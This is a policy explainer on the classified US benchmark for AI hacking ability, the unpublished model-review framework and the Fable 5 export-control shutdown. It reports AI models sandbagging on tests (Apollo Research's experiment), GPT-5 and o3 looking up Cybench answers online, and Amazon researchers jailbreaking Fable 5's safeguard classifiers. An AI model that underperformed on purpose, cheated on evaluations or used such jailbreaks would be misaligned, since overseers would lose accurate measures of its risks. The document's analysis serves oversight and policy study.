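An agency with several tests needs a way to combine them. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

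P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

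With this method, testers can compare models that did not all take the same tests, and officials can set one threshold on the combined scale. But the estimate is less certain when a model has taken few tests. AISI and CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 had a wider margin of error than those for other models because it was based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. The formula also treats hacking as a single ability, even though GPT-5.5 is better at puzzles and Mythos Preview is better at exploits.

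Officials must also decide whether the threshold should stay fixed or rise over time. In *Noteworthy* (2026), a commentary on the order from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), James Sanders points out that a fixed threshold covers a growing share of models as more developers learn to build strong ones. This can happen within months. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. If officials had fixed the threshold at the level of Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, would have reached it by June.

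A rising threshold would keep the number of reviews manageable, but officials would then exempt models as dangerous as ones they had reviewed a few months before. This might be reasonable if defenders had used the time to fix their software, or if the same ability were already freely available. Axios reported in August that the framework defines a covered model partly as one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, which suggests a rising threshold. It also reported that the term had no clear definition.

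The benchmark also needs regular replacement. AISI's set of puzzles had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget of 2.5 million tokens. Testers can still use such a set to show that a model has passed a fixed threshold, but not to set a higher one. In the commentary with Ferren, Nguyen questions whether the agencies will keep up with a technology that changes in months, and warns that otherwise they will "assess yesterday's models against yesterday's threats".

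The 2023 threshold avoided most of these problems because it counted arithmetic operations in training, and that count did not vary from one test to the next. But it left out the computing power that people use after training, which AISI found to matter a great deal. A capability threshold is much more closely tied to the danger the order addresses, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and the result depends on the tasks, the budget and chance.

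### How often would a threshold give the wrong answer?

An invented example shows how large the effect of chance can be. Suppose an agency has 40 tasks and covers any model that solves at least 60% of them, which means 24. A certain model has an even chance on every task, so its true success rate is 50% and it belongs below the line. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

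or about 8 percentage points. The pass mark is only 10 points above the true rate. Adding up the probabilities of every result from 24 to 40 successes gives about 13%, so the agency would cover this model by luck in roughly one test out of eight.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A model with a true success rate of 65% belongs above the line, but it would solve fewer than 24 tasks about a fifth of the time.

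Using more tasks reduces both errors. With 285 tasks, the number in CTF-Archive, the standard error would fall to about 3 points, and the model with the 50% success rate would reach the pass mark only about once in 2,000 tests. Averaging several attempts at each task also helps. Five attempts at each of the 40 tasks would give 200 results and cut the chance of wrongly covering the model to about 0.3%.

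But extra attempts can raise a model's score if the agency counts a task as solved whenever any attempt succeeds. Suppose another model always solves 10 of the 40 tasks, never solves another 10, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20 on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves 20 on average, or 50%. With two attempts, it has a 75% chance of solving each of the uncertain tasks, so it solves 25 on average, or 62.5%. With five attempts, the average is about 29 tasks, or 73%. The extra attempts alone have moved the same model from below the pass mark to well above it.

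Which rule is better depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. If a model has a 30% chance of taking over a network on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But an alert defender may respond to a failed first attempt by repairing the flaw or blocking the account, and then the average success rate is a better guide.

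Wrongly covering a model may put its developer through some weeks of review, but wrongly exempting one may give attackers and defenders a powerful hacking tool on the same day. An agency that worried more about wrong exemptions could set the pass mark somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, or retest every model that came close. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA does either of these.

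### The case for secrecy

Published tasks can leak into the next model's training data, so the model may get marks for remembering an answer it couldn't have worked out. Models with internet access can also look answers up during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI checked records of its own tests for such cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found the solution online and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did. The numbers are small, and testers can block internet access, but they can't remove an answer that a model has already learned.

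CAISI's programming tests suggest that using private tasks can greatly change the measured gap between models. GPT-5.5 was about 6 percentage points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but about 36 points ahead on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of work, so leaked answers may explain only part of this. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

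An intelligence agency has another reason to keep its tasks secret, because realistic ones might copy the equipment in a foreign military network or use flaws that the government has not disclosed. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA was already testing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the agency turned such work into benchmark tasks, publishing them would show those countries what to repair. Hostile developers could also use the tasks to train their own models.

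A secret threshold is also harder to evade. A developer that knew the exact threshold could weaken its model slightly for the test, or stop improving one skill just below it, while the model remained dangerous in other ways.

### The case against secrecy

Evaluators commonly keep their test questions secret, but the order classifies the whole benchmarking process. Sanders calls this unusual because evaluators still routinely publish their methods and results, including for tests of hacking ability. He thinks a classified process could give officials more leeway over which models to cover, but would require much more trust that they would use that leeway properly.

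One drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the test. Before relying on its results for GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Developers can't do the same with a secret benchmark. If the NSA ran a model with the wrong settings or too small a budget, the developer might never know. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert is positioned to catch errors.

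Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know during development whether their models were likely to qualify, but an early answer may no longer hold after more training.

The order also gives developers little way to challenge a result. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label has no legal effect on the developer under the order, but customers, insurers or other agencies might treat it as a warning if they heard about it.

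The argument for appeals is stronger if officials use test results to hold models back. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or give sources for this claim.

Secrecy could also spread to tests that used to be public. A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it continue where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following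 month, so any ban was incomplete or short-lived. Both models are Chinese, however, and the public still has less information about the testing of unreleased American models.

### Public criteria with secret tasks

An agency could publish the benchmark's rules and keep its tasks secret, since most arguments for secrecy concern the tasks and most arguments against it concern the rules. The published rules could cover the kinds of skill tested, the number of tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts, how the agency combines scores, how it treats a model close to the threshold and when it will retest a model after an update. Developers could then run similar tests and estimate the result fairly well.

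CAISI already works roughly like this. It keeps the PortBench tasks private but publishes details that would not help a developer memorise the answers. It explains that models have to rewrite command-line programs in other programming languages, and that it counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. Its report also gives token budgets, standard errors and each model's settings.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the pass mark. Publishing it would help honest developers plan, but would also show dishonest ones how far they could go before a model was covered. One compromise would be to publish an approximate level, such as "able to complete a simulated attack on a small company network without help", and keep the exact number secret. Developers that disagreed with a result could appeal to reviewers with security clearances. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order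 on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Theo Bearman recommends letting qualified outside organisations share the testing, partly because the government may not be able to keep pace with new models alone.

Earlier work on nuclear risks shows that officials can turn secret knowledge into guidance a developer can use. From 2024, Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads, test its models for these risks. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

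The partners in that project wanted a better safeguard, and a filter can improve gradually as they find its mistakes. The NSA's benchmark, by contrast, has to produce a yes or no for each model, so an error near the threshold immediately affects which models are covered.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the tasks are secret. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored 0.92. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chat. This is a concern for hacking tests, which mostly use agents.

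Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research, several models gave more wrong answers than usual in arithmetic after reading a document that said the developer would remove the skill if they scored highly. The researchers gave the models this reason to underperform, so the experiment shows that models can sandbag but not how often they would in a government test.

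A hacking benchmark could create a similar incentive, since a high score brings extra scrutiny. The model would need to know about the threshold, but the order is public and later models' training data may well mention it. Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning, by checking whether it fails easy tasks but passes hard ones, or by training it further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. They could also make their simulated networks more realistic, since a network with no defenders and a guaranteed route to the end may be fairly easy to recognise as a test.

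### What a hacking test leaves out

Bearman thinks the threshold should also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a model's ability to speed up AI research by itself. Otherwise the government might not notice other dangers until they appeared. CAISI's report shows why separate tests are useful. GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest American models at hacking, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI measured how detailed these answers were, not how accurate, so the result is evidence of weaker safeguards rather than greater skill.

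A capability score is also a poor measure of how easily customers could misuse the model. With its ordinary safeguards on, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks. Two models with equal scores could therefore pose quite different risks after release. If the NSA measures only capability, as the order's wording suggests, better safeguards would not keep a model below the threshold.

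Even within cybersecurity, tests built on puzzles and simulated networks can miss important capabilities. VandeHei reports that the NSA and CAISI learned from Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google that the companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. CTF-Archive, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" were not designed to measure that kind of discovery.

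The order also leaves a gap for models that a company keeps for itself, because its timetable starts from a planned release to others. O'Brien points out that developers use their most capable models internally first, often long before the public gets them, and never release some. He wants the benchmark to include these models whatever the company plans to do with them. Sanders thinks leaving them out could encourage developers to keep more of their work in-house.

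## What is known about the unpublished framework?

The framework is the procedure a developer follows if it agrees to show the government a covered model. According to the White House, the agencies finished it by their deadline of 1 August 2026. The White House has not published it, and no full copy or signed agreement was publicly known by early December. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who described a meeting on 4 August.

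### The August meeting

On Monday 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* carried the same confirmation, also without details. The official also told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

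The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some unnamed smaller companies as attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but quotes one source as saying that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the administration generally left out smaller and open-source companies. These accounts can all be true if a few small companies attended and most were never invited, but nobody has published a list.

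It is also unclear how much the largest developers saw beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published on the day of the meeting, says those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. The three may have commented on an outline, or the text may have changed since. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

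Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Two days earlier, Forlini called the text a draft and could not establish whether it was final. Attendees had also talked about another event to follow. The companies may therefore have accepted the plan in principle without signing anything.

### What the order fixes and what reporters have added

The text of Order 14409 that the White House published in June settles a few points. The second column of the table shows what reporters learned in August, mainly from people briefed on the meetings.

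| | Order 14409 | Press reports, August 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those past a classified hacking threshold, which the NSA's director decides | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define these terms |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Developers should submit models close to launch | What happens if officials want longer |
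| Reviewers | Three secretaries design the framework and consult others | Various officials, with no single office in charge | Who has the last word |
| Security | "Appropriate" protection and nondisclosure terms | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Which employees, and who is liable for a leak |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | No names or criteria | Whether foreign governments qualify |

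The best-supported of these reports is that the framework leaves out open models. Axios reported this, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, heard the same from three people familiar with the policy. Both outlets relied on anonymous sources, and some of these could be the same people. The details about storage and employees come only from Axios' sources.

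### Which models are covered?

The day after the meeting, Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, asked in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) what makes a model covered by the framework, how long a review can last, who decides which organisations get access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn. In October Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking which models the framework covers, as well as who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

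The reported definition of covered models is narrower than the order's because it leaves out open models, however good they are at hacking. It may also be wider in another respect, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's hacking threshold does not cover. However, the agencies cannot amend a presidential order, so the phrase may only describe models that pass the NSA's benchmark, though nobody outside the process can check this.

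De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will need review. She compares the framework with export controls, which have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The companies in the August briefing could not predict whether their models would need review because officials had not clearly defined their terms.

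Leaving out open models seems to conflict with the order's purpose, since a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy offers a partial explanation. He calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and says it was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, which China does not care about. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them.

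Hoefer's explanation does not cover American companies that publish their weights, since these companies could cooperate just as OpenAI does. Nvidia supports open models, and its staff took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing suggests he may have influenced the exemption, but no source reports that he asked for it.

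The framework reportedly also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. This protects people who already use such a model, but leaves unclear whether an American developer may volunteer an open model for review before publishing it. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could.

### How long can a review last?

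The order allows access for up to 30 days, and no report suggests that the framework changed this limit. However, two reported terms could make the review period more burdensome for developers. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and employees' access would be limited during the review.

Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the developer could not continue its own testing as usual during the government's review, so a review of up to a month could cause a delay of the same length. The developer would also have to stop or reduce its own use of the model, for example in writing code, which would partly close the order's gap on internal use. But Axios does not identify the employees, so the limit could also apply to government staff, or only to people with no role in the review.

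De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the review period starts, when officials may extend it or what happens when it ends. She bases this on the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released in June as a limited preview at the government's request. For example, suppose a developer submits a model on 1 September and the reviewers find a serious problem on 29 September. The order does not require the developer to wait beyond 1 October, but if the framework includes a promise to fix such problems before release, a developer that signed it might have to wait longer.

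No report mentions an appeal process. De Mooy argues that a company cannot meaningfully contest a decision it does not understand, and that it would need written reasons as well as notice. If several officials share the review, a developer may not know whom to ask.

### Partners and foreign testers

Trusted partners get early access to a model that may be able to find flaws in their rivals' software as well as their own. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models. She noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them, which she calls "industrial policy without accountability".

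The Center for American Progress gives an extreme hypothetical example: before an election, officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The example supports publishing the criteria, because an excluded organisation that cannot see them could not tell whether it was refused for security or political reasons.

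Conner's question about foreign governments matters in practice because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests American models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not respond.

The order does not forbid a developer from sharing its model with the British government. But if the British institute counts as a trusted partner, the order would give it access only after the American review, which could mean a wait of up to 30 days. The nondisclosure terms could also stop a developer from passing on what American testers found. In that case, the two governments would have to repeat each other's work or exchange results directly.

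British testing continued while the agencies were completing the framework. Nolan reports that the institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, with key cyber safeguards switched off. Both companies had already begun releasing those models, so the tests do not show whether British officials may still see a model before any other outsider does.

### Requests for publication

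On 3 August, the day the official confirmed that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions. Several overlap with De Mooy's, such as who makes decisions and how a company can appeal. The senators also asked whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking, and how officials would distinguish a single trick for getting past a model's safeguards from a capability too dangerous to release.

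The senators also asked what law allowed officials to request changes to a model informally, perhaps while mentioning possible export controls, and how agencies kept records of these requests. This matters because publishing the framework would reveal only the formal procedure, which might not include a phone call asking a developer to change its model.

The senators argued that unpredictable rules push customers towards Chinese models. They said that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the government restricted two Anthropic models in June. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. The senators also cited a hacked American company that turned to a Chinese model during its investigation because American models refused to do the security work. A published framework would not necessarily change those refusals.

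One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Either a senator who oversees the NSA lacked these answers in August, or he wanted them on the public record. No public reply from the administration is known.

A broader group wrote to Trump on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has 28 signatories, including Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs the text because it is drafting its own rules for frontier models.

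The day after the letter, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret. It remained secret when Conner wrote on 13 October.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project came closer to obtaining the text by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exceptions. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. By early November, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is the latest known development.

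### The administration's reasons

Officials have said very little about why they are withholding the document. The White House declined to comment when Axios reported on 4 August that it had no plans to publish it. The official who had spoken to Axios the day before came closest to an explanation, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The remark suggests that the framework, or much of it, is not classified. Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. The administration therefore appears to have chosen to keep the framework secret when it was free to publish it. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the choice "baffling". Londoño (2026), who had welcomed the voluntary approach in June, also criticised the decision.

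The official did not mention some plausible reasons for keeping the framework unpublished. A description of where the government stores unreleased models, and who can access them, would help a thief. Officials may also want to revise the terms as they learn, or offer different terms to different developers. The risk of theft would justify removing a few pages, but it wouldn't explain why the rules for choosing partners or appealing a decision must be secret. Hiding the benchmark's tasks is meant to stop developers from training models to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to these rules either.

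### Do secret rules favour large companies?

The coalition argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and help them shape regulation in their own favor. This argument is stronger for some kinds of small developers than for others.

Most AI developers are far from the frontier. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would lose little by not reading rules that would not apply to them. These companies may even benefit from the framework, because the leaders could have to hold back a finished model for weeks while smaller competitors launch when they like. Nolan reports that some people made the same point about open-weight developers.

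The disadvantage is greater for a small company about to reach the frontier with a closed model. Without the text, it can't compare the confidentiality terms with what its investors and customers will accept. It doesn't know what secure storage to arrange, whether its engineers will lose access to the model for a month, or how to plan a launch date around the review. OpenAI and Anthropic can have their lawyers study these points in advance. But even they can't look up the hacking threshold, which is classified and would stay classified if the framework were published.

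Developers might learn much of what is unpublished by asking the government. The order lets any developer ask whether a model under development is covered, and Axios reported that participating companies would receive the details. CAISI is an obvious place to start because it already has testing agreements with five developers. A small company with a strong model could probably get the framework's text by offering to take part, since the government wants to see such models.

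Even with private contact, the company could not check whether officials had offered it the same terms as Google, and it would be negotiating after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on the draft. It would also have to approach the government before knowing what taking part involved, which is the complicated choice Semafor described.

The main risk for an open-weight developer is that customers come to treat government review as a mark of quality. A bank might prefer a model the government has examined, and the open-weight developer may have no way to get its own model reviewed. Officials could privately tell the developer whether it may volunteer, but that would not reassure the bank. No source reports customers choosing models on this basis so far, and some experts expect the exemption to help open-weight developers instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White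 House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

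## Why did the government shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 ten days after the order?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier. Amazon had told officials that its researchers could get past the model's safeguards. Officials feared this would give users access to the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The company thought the government had overreacted, but it strengthened the safeguards and restored access on 1 July.

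### A public version of Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software. Fable 5 was the company's first Mythos-class model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

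Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that appear to involve help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This annoyed users, but it meant someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material.

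A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor one gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A more serious one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak. It also planned to catch misuse through monitoring, and kept customers' data for 30 days to do so.

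### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least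 five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

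The formal order came later, at 5:21 p.m., and took effect immediately. According to the more detailed reports, the 90-minute deadline came with the earlier telephone demand, though some accounts, including the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, attach it to the order. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence to provide either model to any foreign country, or to any foreign national anywhere. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson,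 says he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But he gave no details of the threat, and Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was the reason.

### How using a model can count as an export

US export rules on technology can cover information. When someone in the US shares controlled technology with a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed export. For example, a company in California that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa is treated as having exported it to India. The rule does not apply to sharing with US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

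Commerce usually publishes a list of the items it controls. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to consult the public first, so it can act within hours. Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Lutnick used the same kind of letter for an AI service.

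The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because giving them access inside the United States could also be a deemed export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest case for export controls because they are the technology itself. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, but some employees work with them. He points out that the restriction could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

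Anthropic could not easily tell which of its customers were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but a French student in Boston may look the same to Anthropic as an American one. Business customers make this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into their own tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee can use the model without logging in to Anthropic.

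With enough time, Anthropic could have asked customers to prove their nationality, or required companies to keep foreign staff away from the model. But the order gave it no time, and every foreign user it missed could have been a violation. The only way to be sure of complying was to suspend the service for everyone, including Americans.

### Did export law cover the service?

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic "releases" technology when the model answers a customer's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

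The department's past advice supports Anthropic here. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters would probably not have needed the bill if Commerce clearly had that power already.

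The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

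Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. Instructions for a cyberattack could qualify if they contained information necessary for using controlled hacking software, but a cooking recipe could not. This argument would better support a restriction on dangerous answers than a ban on all foreign use, unless the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

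The order was also unusually broad. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he required a licence for Canadians and Britons too. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used that power before.

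Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation and notice steps that the Act requires for such controls. Their twelve questions also covered the evidence for the order and the conditions for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later with the legal question unsettled.

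### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix.

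Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It said that if the government recalled models for faults this small, developers would have to stop nearly all new releases.

The company later published a fuller comparison, which found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All the models it tested could also write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released the year before.

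Some outsiders agreed after looking at the details. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a defender would normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the jailbreak did not let anyone give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. He told Axios that Amazon had not claimed it did (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

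Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures when SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* appeared, and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They argued that defenders needed such models to repair their code before attackers found the flaws. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reports that they also wanted future restrictions to give companies time to fix problems first.

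Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the controls, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. The 126 signatures show that many specialists shared Anthropic's view, but not that each signatory had tested it independently.

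The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. Most of it comes from the company or from people who worked with that account, but the comparison names the models, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. It is less clear whether someone could have developed the same technique into something worse. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. By that reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's, because an attacker could gain more by widening it.

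### Earlier distrust

Amazon's report reached officials who already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. In a dispute over a Pentagon contract earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company challenged in court.

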